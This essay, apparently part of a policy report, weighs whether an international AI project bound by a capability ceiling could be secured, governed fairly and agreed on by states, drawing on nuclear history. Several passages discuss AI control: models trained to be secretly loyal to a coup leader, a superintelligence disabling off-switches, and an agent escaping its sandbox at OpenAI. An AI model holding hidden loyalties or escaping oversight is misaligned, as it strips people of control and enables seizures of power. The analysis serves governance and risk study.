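But dividing the weights protects much less once a model is running. The chips need unencrypted weights to do their calculations, so a technician with enough access could copy them from memory. Chips that decrypt weights only inside a sealed part of the hardware would make this harder, but their makers would have to keep that seal secure against governments. Anyone who could question the model freely could also use its answers to train an imitation. And the founders could not withdraw their consent after unlocking the model unless the computers regularly deleted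 the key and required the founders to supply it again.

Dividing the weights would do even less to enforce the ceiling. The computers must be able to read and change the weights throughout training, so the founders' shares would not stop the managers from training a model above the limit, though six founders might have to agree before anyone used it. Governments could adapt the idea by requiring six shares to start each large training run, and again every week to continue it. The computers would have to be unable to run without this permission, so the founders would again face the problem of whether they can trust hardware on someone else's territory.

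### Who may raise the ceiling

A project can also exceed its original limit lawfully, by persuading its members to raise it. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares the conditions states might set for raising a limit. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training compute, and judges each condition by four standards. The first is accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. The second is verifiability, meaning that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met. The other two are sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep, and precedent, or how well similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

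| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States have created a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
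| A later body will set the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A global project scores high on verifiability because everyone can see whether it exists. It scores medium on accuracy because its existence would not make AI safe, although it would let states move resources from the race into safety research. It scores poorly on precedent and sovereignty because it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one member. If lifting the ceiling required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ceiling in place by refusing.

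These ratings suggest that creating a project is a poor reason to raise the ceiling. Finke notes that the project would still have to decide when to restrict its own work and when to resume it. If states set up a bound project at the start of an agreement, they would meet the condition on the first day, before learning anything about alignment.

Readiness is the most accurate condition, and Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. But readiness is difficult to define. Finke describes a trial in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers to ten test questions. Nobody succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first trial as its condition, states would have raised the ceiling in reliance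 on safeguards that failed within days.

The people who run the project should not set the condition for raising its ceiling or judge whether it has been met. Finke points out that anyone with an economic interest in AI will try to satisfy such a condition whether or not the danger has fallen. An exclusive project would have that interest and would also employ most of the people able to judge the evidence. A separate body could hire some of them on secondment, pay them itself, and forbid them to return to the project for a few years.

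Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the parties create a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions must cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. The parties would have to approve them, which protects cautious states from a lax organisation and impatient states from an overly strict one. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

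A state could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events such as a country outside the agreement nearing the frontier. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period is fairly short, near the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

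These terms are sensible for getting states to sign, and none of the eight groups of treaties that Finke examined set particular criteria for ending the treaty completely. But they suit an exclusive project badly, because a member that wanted no ceiling could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and the whole agreement would apparently lapse. The outside ban would end along with the project's own limit, so companies and states would start racing again, perhaps with several years of accumulated chips. As with Plan A, a safer default would be to leave the limits in force. Governments would be more reluctant to sign a treaty with that default, and might do so only if they had a right to withdraw. The treaty would then have to settle what happened to the data centres and model copies in a departing country.

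### Fewer sites to guard and more nationalities inside

A project that kept to its own ceiling could still undermine it if its secrets leaked. MacAskill argues that a monopoly could more easily secure its model weights, and that more government involvement could also help. One organisation could put all its best security engineers in a few data centres, whereas ten companies would have to compete for those engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. But MacAskill warns that involving more countries could make information harder to protect.

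Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis, shows how this can happen. He became a British subject in 1942 and came to the United States with the British mission to the Manhattan Project. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and passed its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. If the members of a joint project accept each other's assurances in this way, a spy could get in through whichever member has the weakest background checks, so the members would need to vet everyone by a common procedure. Common vetting would not be enough by itself, since Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, also gave secrets to the Soviets.

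The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan is a closer parallel to a joint AI laboratory. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together in centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them at high speed. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor. In 1974 he translated German centrifuge designs for the Dutch side, which gave him access to some of the programme's most sensitive documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the designs and of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

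An AI spy might not need to steal any weights, just as Khan did not need to steal a centrifuge. A training method can fit in a few pages or in an engineer's memory, and dividing the weights would not protect it. Khan got his chance partly because the partners had to exchange designs across languages and through contractors. An AI project with nine founders, several hired companies and data centres in many countries would create similar opportunities.

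Weights stolen from a project bound by the ceiling would also be useful to a covert project. The thief would get a model just below the ceiling and could skip pretraining, the stage that inspectors can most easily recognise from the traffic between chips. The thief might then use reinforcement learning to take the model above the ceiling in a data centre that seemed to be serving customers. A bound project therefore needs nearly the same security as an exempt one, although a theft from an exempt project would do more immediate harm because the stolen model would already be above the ceiling.

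The project could reduce these risks by sharing less than Intelsat, which gave its members technical information about its satellites. Founders could hold their shares of the key without seeing the training methods, and each researcher could see only the parts needed for their own work. But secrecy inside the project would weaken the checks on it. A member whose inspectors cannot read the code has to take the managers' word that they are staying below the ceiling. The best compromise may be to give full access to a small, strictly vetted inspection team from several countries, but not to the national delegations. A team of 50 would add 50 potential spies, but that seems a reasonable risk to take to know whether the project obeys its own limit.

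## Who would hold power over the project, and by what right

Even if the project kept to its limit and lost no secrets, the people running it would have better AI than anyone else could lawfully build. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three kinds of catastrophe that advanced AI could bring: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to the AI itself. Supporters of a monopoly hope it would prevent the chaos and the loss of control, but critics worry that it would concentrate power.

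### From monopoly to political control

People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, whoever controlled those systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

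*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace human staff with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a small group could have exclusive use of a model that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and act before anyone else had one like it. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, having independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities.

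A monopoly makes the last two routes easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project has no competitors with similar models, so it doesn't need to sell its best system to keep up. Fewer outsiders would also have both the technical skill to find a hidden loyalty and the motive to expose it.

Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate compartments and risk prison for leaks. Those rules would hinder spies, but also an engineer who wanted to warn a parliament that the director was training a model to obey him personally. Any project with such rules needs a protected way for staff to report abuse to people outside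 management in more than one country.

### One Western project or several

In a 2024 analysis, Forethought compared a single Western project, closely tied to the American government, with several regulated projects. On most points, it found that having a single project could make things better or worse.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. But rival companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research, and regulation could limit the worst of their competition. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western compute should lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own compute or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat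 China would also find it hard to explain a pause to voters, however long its lead.

The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more valuable target, so other states might attack it harder, and before its defences were ready. A merger would not reduce weaknesses that depend on the total size of the effort, such as the number of employees and buildings. Forethought concludes that centralisation would probably do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

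The analysis finds a clear direction only for power, which a single project would concentrate more than several would. A single project would have more resources than any of several competitors. It would lack their strong incentive to sell better products to more people for less money, so the rest of the world would have worse AI and be less able to resist it. It would also become more entangled with the government, because a president can supervise one project closely but has less time for each of five.

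Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, though it calls the question very uncertain and warns against confidence that centralising would be good. A well-designed single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk analyses, and stay out of lobbying and the media. But the government could reverse these policies. Competition is harder to reverse, because a company that stops serving its customers loses them to competitors.

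The analysts also list ways in which this judgement could be wrong. Regulators may fail to restrain several companies, or securing them all may prove impossible. The most important is that the analysts may have misjudged the relative size of the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but a reader who puts it at 50% could reasonably accept much more concentration of power for a small gain in safety.

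The conclusion only partly applies to an international project. If China were a member, as MAGIC's founders hoped, the arguments about racing China and guarding against Chinese theft would be much weaker. The argument about power would be stronger, because nobody outside the project would have comparable AI. The analysis also compares one advancing project with several, not with a world in which everyone stops at a ceiling. It comes close to that option when it suggests that several projects could need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI, which would in effect be a ceiling without a joint laboratory.

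It also suggests a way to limit any leader's advantage. The leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If training compute grows about 3.2-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows

3.2 × 3 = 9.6-fold a year

so the buyers would be about a year behind. For an exempt project, a year could be the difference between an AI that helps researchers and one that replaces them. A bound project could keep the gap smaller by giving outsiders access to its strongest permitted model. It should do so over the internet and not hand over the weights, because a covert project could use those as a starting point for a forbidden model.

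### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) presents an extreme version of the argument about power. If developers learn to align AI, the first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions or principles the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word. If AI research then accelerates sharply, AGI soon becomes superintelligence. The board would control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a rival. The board would decide whether to share that power.

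Whether the project would end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves itself, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project needs outsiders such as chipmakers. Forethought says it cannot rule out self-improvement that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has soldiers and can take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment until they received the model weights.

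These outside pressures would work less well against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might contain the whole chip supply chain. A coalition would therefore give the project better internal checks but weaken the external ones. If the project were a worldwide laboratory, no outside state could put pressure on it.

Forethought still concludes that the risk of an accidental world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a company or a single state. Company boards were not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive who controlled AGI might ignore the directors. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought also favours interim terms, because people would design a lasting government better after more thought and with advice from advanced AI. It wants voting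 shares that do not change with population, because after AGI a country might win a majority by creating billions of digital citizens, or by raising children in artificial wombs with robot carers. It acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually bear little relation to how many people each country had.

This scenario depends almost entirely on an intelligence explosion, so it is mainly an argument against exempting the project from the ceiling. A project that stopped while AI research still needed people would not gain the sudden advantage that gives a laboratory the power of a government. But it would be the best placed to gain that advantage if its members later raised the ceiling, so they should settle who controls the project before raising it.

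### Would the members check one another?

Supporters of a coalition reply that governments naturally check one another. MacAskill expects each member to demand safeguards because each fears that the others will leave it powerless. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, also argues for involving several countries, because democracies sometimes fail, and if only one democracy controlled the most advanced AI, its collapse would put everyone in danger.

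Bengio also thinks concentrated power leads to worse decisions about safety. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that picks the single explanation that best fits its data and treats it as certain. He likens democratic debate to Bayesian reasoning, which keeps every plausible explanation and weighs each by how probable it is. This is an analogy, not evidence, but it explains why a project with several independent governments on its board might hear the case for stopping.

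The safeguards must still work when there is the most to gain from breaking them. In a 2024 analysis, Forethought asks what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". Nobody has a good answer for an exempt project. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines today, but that threat won't work if a superintelligence in American data centres can design a replacement. South Korea could recall its engineers, but by then the project would no longer need them. Courts and votes would constrain the strongest member only as long as it chose to respect them.

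In a project bound by a capability ceiling, the members' threats would still be effective. The strongest permitted model would still need human researchers, foreign suppliers and customers, so a government that tried to take over the project would suffer serious losses. Other countries might also have models almost as good. Because the models would not improve suddenly, the other members would have months or years to respond if one broke the rules.

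Even so, a project bound by a ceiling could do harm. A system at roughly human level can run in millions of copies, which could be enough to replace a police force or a civil service. If everybody may use the same model, power depends on who owns the chips that run it. A bound project with 5% of the world's AI chips would have about 5% of the AI labour, which would make it important but far from dominant. With 80% of the chips, it could dominate everyone else without training a forbidden model. The treaty should therefore limit the project's share of the world's compute as well as the capability of its models, and let other organisations run the permitted models on their own machines. Plan A would spread capability among dozens of companies in much the same way.

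### Bengio's network of laboratories

Some designs would spread the project across several institutions. Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the network, perhaps pool some of its computing power, and set common safety standards. The laboratories would share their discoveries with one another and keep them secret from everyone else.

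Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, by which Bengio means dangerous AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. The rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. If they discovered something safe and useful, for example in medicine, they would pass it on to universities and companies. Bengio rejects commercial funding because investors would put market share ahead of safety. He sees dangers in government money too, so he wants the democracies to negotiate the terms together.

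He argues that if one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have defensive systems at least as capable. This would be a real advantage over a monopoly, whose only laboratory could be the source of the disaster. But more laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five laboratories, and that each has a 2% chance a year of losing control of an AI and a separate 2% chance of falling under the control of a would-be dictator. If the chances are independent, the yearly risks are:

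| | One laboratory | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loses control of an AI | 2% | 9.6% |
| A dictator controls most of the laboratories | 2% | under 0.01% |

The network is far better protected against a political takeover but almost five times as likely to have an accident. Whether that is a good trade depends on the other laboratories' ability to contain a rogue AI. If attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may with engineered diseases, four friendly AIs might not be enough to stop one. The laboratories would also not be fully independent, because a secret loyalty or a faulty alignment method could spread to all five through shared research.

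Bengio designed the network to build defensive AI that surpasses rogue AI, not to enforce a ceiling, so its laboratories would have to keep ahead of the most dangerous systems anyone else might build. In practice they would be a group of exempt projects, though without a formal monopoly. The same structure would be safer below a ceiling, where an escaped model would do less damage and be easier to contain. MAGIC's founders allowed for fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of one. If the project is itself bound by the ceiling and can afford the extra security, this seems a better choice than a single site.

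### A switch in many hands

A multi-sovereign scheme would centralise AI development but share the power to stop it among many states. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few closely monitored facilities. At first it would have a strong executive modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the six-country body that preceded the European Union. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and a large enough minority of states could impose a pause in AI development even if the executive objected.

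Its members would also hold remote off-switches for the computers. Perhaps 30% of the members could together shut a facility down. In a project with 50 members, any 15 could do this, so protecting a dangerous training run would take the support of at least 36. As a last resort, a state could attack the facilities with missiles. The organisation would build the facilities in remote places so that such an attack would kill few people.

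The best feature of this design is that the power to stop the project lies outside it. Even a captured board that could ignore a hostile vote could not easily carry on if outsiders cut off the project's electricity.

Members would not have equal power, however. All of them would share control of the collective switch, but only a few countries have missiles that could reach a distant data centre. Fifteen states could use the switch to halt a project that had begun to favour one country's companies, but they could not use it to make the project treat everyone fairly.

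This scheme, too, works better with a capability ceiling. It lets its organisation develop AI beyond human level if the organisation judges this safe, and a superintelligence might find a way to disable the switches or shoot down the missiles. The members' last safeguard would then depend on the system it was supposed to restrain. A project bound by a ceiling would remain vulnerable to the switches and missiles, so its members could still stop it.

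### Nine founders and everyone else

Even if the members could control the project, outsiders could ask what right the members had to decide for them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, calls his choice of nine founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States a meaningful say.

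The United Nations estimates that in 2025 the United States had about 347 million people, Japan 123 million, Germany 84 million, the United Kingdom 70 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 40 million, Australia 27 million, the Netherlands 18 million and New Zealand 5 million. Together these nine countries had 766 million of the world's 8.23 billion people, or 9.3%, which makes the group unrepresentative.

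| | Population | Share of world population | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | 4.2% | 52% |
| Other eight founders | 419 million | 5.1% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 7.46 billion | 90.7% | 10%, plus any they buy |

India, with about 1.46 billion people, would receive roughly 1% of the equity if it respected the ban and bought no more, assuming that the 10% pool goes only to countries outside the founding group. Per person, the United States would own more than 200 times as much of the project as India.

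The inequality can also be measured with the Gini coefficient, which Bostrom used to compare share ownership with a national project. He scored an American project at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at 0.90–0.92. A project shared equally by everyone in the nine founding countries would score 0.91, or 0.94 if the founders' control is weighted by their planned equity. The coalition is therefore more equal than an American project, but by less than one might expect from nine member countries.

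Forethought argues that once hundreds of millions of people are represented, including everybody else would bring a fairly small further gain. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by ten eight times, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by ten about once more. But by that reckoning, giving the vote to the remaining 90.7% of the world matters no more than enlarging a dictatorship from one man to a committee of ten. The argument shows that avoiding a dictator matters enormously, but not that the people left out have little to complain about.

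The note also argues, more practically, that the United States would probably refuse an equal global vote and might go ahead alone. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. That is a reason to worry about a global majority, although 31% is not reassuring either. The note's last argument is that most of those affected, including future generations and animals, could not vote in either system, which is true but does not justify excluding people who could.

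Consent is harder to obtain for a monopoly than for a shared laboratory. CERN does not need approval from anyone outside Europe, because it does not forbid them to do physics. An exclusive AI project would restrict outsiders, and MacAskill's version would cut off AI trade with countries that refused to comply. A government that accepts such terms to avoid being shut out has not freely consented to them.

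A project bound by the ceiling has a much better case for its authority than an exempt one. It can tell outsiders that it obeys the same limit as they do, for a reason that applies to everyone, whereas an exempt project asks them to give up something it keeps. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same imbalance, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. In return, the five agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, and many of the other members still complain that the five have not kept that commitment.

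Outsiders would also need a way to hold the project to account. Members could publish the principles their models are meant to follow and let inspectors from non-member countries check that the models follow them. This would reveal much less than disclosing their training methods. It would matter most for an exempt project, because outsiders would otherwise have to trust its promise not to violate anyone's sovereignty.

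Sharing the benefits would make the arrangement fairer and safer. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Forethought's note on world government warns that countries that fear being ruled by the project may steal its models, neglect safety in a rush to catch up, or bomb its data centres, and that money and credible guarantees would give them less reason to. But a country could grow rich from the project's profits and still have no influence over the AI that shaped its future.

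A project run by the United Nations would be more inclusive. Bostrom doubts that the countries with the money and the chips would agree to it, or that such an organisation could act fast enough. Secrets would also be hard to keep among staff from nearly 200 countries. Speed would matter less to a project bound by a capability ceiling, because it would not have to outpace anyone.

### What Americans think

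Several surveys have asked Americans who should control advanced AI, and most found support for international arrangements. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the most relevant one, a RAND survey in the spring of 2025 which asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among those who chose one of the named options, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Private firms and the American government each had moderate support.

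People who cared more about oversight were more likely to favour a multinational partnership. Each extra point of concern on a ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23%. People who worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended to prefer the American government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues suggest that the wider rivalry with China may have to ease before Americans will accept control by institutions outside the United States.

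Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, asked another 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations were among the top choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and technology companies came fourth. In the same survey, 65% said that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. This suggests that many Americans would be uneasy about an exempt project, even one run by scientists.

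Gallup asked a question closer to MacAskill's plan. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% alone. More Democrats than Republicans chose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but most people in both parties who had a view preferred some form of partnership to working alone. Gallup did not offer the option of a project that included China.

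Support is weaker when people have to give something up. In two small survey experiments with 79 Americans in total, people gave a joint international project an average score of 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7 when the alternative was a competitive race. That wording probably raised the scores, since few people like the sound of a race. *AI Governance*, from the non-profit Fathom, reports that 83% favoured slowing AGI development until people understood the risks better, when the question mentioned no cost. When people had to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, they preferred coordination by only 49% to 41%. Fathom found that support dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

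None of these questions described a laboratory with a legal monopoly or covered whether it should obey the limit it imposed on others. The respondents were also all American. Their support would make it easier for an American president to sign a treaty, but it could not substitute for the consent of people in other countries.

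## Whether states and companies would join

The governments and companies that a single project needs most would give up the most by joining. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the plan.

### The Baruch negotiations

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American offer at the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had argued that cheating is easier to spot when only the authority may do dangerous nuclear work. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his version as more hawkish and friendlier to business. Private companies would keep the mines. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift,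 and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could veto the punishment in the Security Council.

The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would first let the authority survey its uranium, while the Americans revealed nothing comparable. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why it could go on making them in the meantime. If the process broke down after the survey, the Americans would know which sites to bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

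Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but they opposed stationing inspectors permanently and proposed almost nothing for detecting hidden plants. The United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

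The veto probably mattered little. Critics such as Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had made the veto so central to his case to the American public that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed the plan. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

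### Could the plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. American leaders wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. Stalin had already committed to building one, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their regime. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. They can imagine the plan succeeding only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in 1945, the two countries were equally strong, or their leaders feared an arms race far more.

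Matthew Rendall puts more weight on that last condition. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his 2026 paper on the history of the bomb, he writes that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. When control would have been easiest, people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival. By the time most agreed that it did, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. Most historians see Baruch as a hard bargainer, but Zaidi and Dafoe note one view that he designed the plan as propaganda.

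If rivalry alone doomed the Baruch Plan, a similar plan for AI will fail as long as the United States and China remain rivals. But if disagreement about the danger was also necessary for its failure, clear evidence of danger could make an agreement possible. A single case cannot settle which explanation is right, though American overconfidence gives Rendall some support. Officials who expected a long nuclear monopoly had little reason to trade it away. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, and he compared its industry to an oxcart beside an American automobile.

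### The leader's lead and the follower's place

The same bargaining problem would arise over AI. If the ceiling lets the follower climb to the leader's level, the leader loses its lead, but if it stops everyone where they are, the follower stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

Invented numbers can show when a deal is possible. Suppose each country values winning a race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at 20, and a disaster that ruins both at 0. The United States is ahead and has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. If the chance of disaster is d, racing is worth

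United States: (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) × (1 − d) = 84(1 − d)

China: (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) × (1 − d) = 36(1 − d)

Suppose also that an equal ceiling, which allows China to catch up, is worth 60 to each country, and that a frozen ceiling, which keeps both where they are, is worth 75 to the United States and 30 to China.

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing (US, China) | Frozen ceiling | Equal ceiling |
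|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6, 32.4 | Both refuse | Only China accepts |
| 20% | 67.2, 28.8 | Both accept | Only China accepts |
| 30% | 58.8, 25.2 | Both accept | Both accept |

Whether both countries would join depends mostly on how likely they think disaster is. If they put the chance at 10%, neither type of ceiling attracts both countries, and at 30% both types do. Side payments help most between these levels. At 20%, the equal ceiling leaves the United States 7.2 points worse off than racing would and China 31.2 points better off, so China could compensate the United States, perhaps with trade concessions, and still gain.

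China would be much harder to persuade to join an American-led project that is exempt from the ceiling. If China considers watching the project build superintelligence no better than losing the race, then even if the project is perfectly safe, China should refuse unless it thinks racing carries more than a 44% chance of disaster. MacAskill's offer of equity and cheap access would lower this threshold, but only if China believed that the project would keep its promises once it had superintelligence.

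A joint laboratory can also make an equal ceiling harder for the leading country to accept. Chinese companies would need time to catch up under a ceiling on national developers, but if the United States and China staffed a laboratory together, American researchers might have to share their methods on the first day.

### What Washington and Beijing want

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, towards the lower end of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. Seven months of progress was worth about 0.013 in log-perplexity on OpenAI's scale at the rate before February 2026, and is worth about 0.09 at the rate since then. If Chinese developers are improving as fast as American ones, the United States would give up a lead about seven times larger on this scale than a seven-month lead was before February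 2026.

The American government says that it wants to keep this lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will go on leading China and everyone else. They also point out that his administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems at odds with that goal. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If China is not racing, its consent should be easier to get, but it may still object to a treaty that forbids it to catch up.

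The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

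Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November produced less than supporters of a ceiling would want. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump also said the two countries needed some joint guardrails, but gave no details. The two leaders remained far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

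Both positions fit the bargaining problem. Restrictions tend to help a country that is behind, as Gromyko's plan to destroy all atomic bombs would have helped the Soviet Union, so we can infer little from Xi's support for cooperation about what he would give up. Trump's refusal is what one would expect from a leader who thinks his country is winning and the danger is small. A better test would be whether each government accepts a measure that puts it at some disadvantage, such as letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre. Nothing announced so far limits which AI systems either country may train.

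### What could change their minds

A shared fear of AI would probably do more to make states and companies join than any treaty clause. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. He thinks beliefs like this explain why states later accepted inspections they would otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. AI has not yet produced anything like Hiroshima. An agent's escape from its sandbox at OpenAI led the company to pause, but did not lead the American government to support a ceiling.

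Even leaders who see the danger may put off acting on it. Rendall explains in his summary that each government can gain from taking a small risk while leaving most of the eventual harm to others. A president might accept a 2% chance that the next model causes a catastrophe, and the next president might do the same for the model after that. After ten such decisions, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 18%. A treaty lets governments consider the whole series at once, which makes stopping look more attractive than it does when they decide one model at a time.

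A ceiling could also remove one of the reasons to race. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country is sure it could strike back after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. A country that is behind in AI may therefore never feel safe. If everyone had to stop at the same level, a follower could expect to reach it and stay there. Countries would still compete over how many copies of their models they could run, so they might also have to limit the number of chips. A project exempt from the ceiling would not create such a plateau, because its members would keep moving further ahead of outsiders.

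Negotiators could avoid Baruch's mistake by making both sides take risks at the same time. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. If the two opened equal numbers of chips to inspectors at each stage, China would have revealed everything when the United States had revealed only a fifth. If each opened 10% of its own chips at a time, they would finish together, and either could stop early without having revealed a much larger share than the other.

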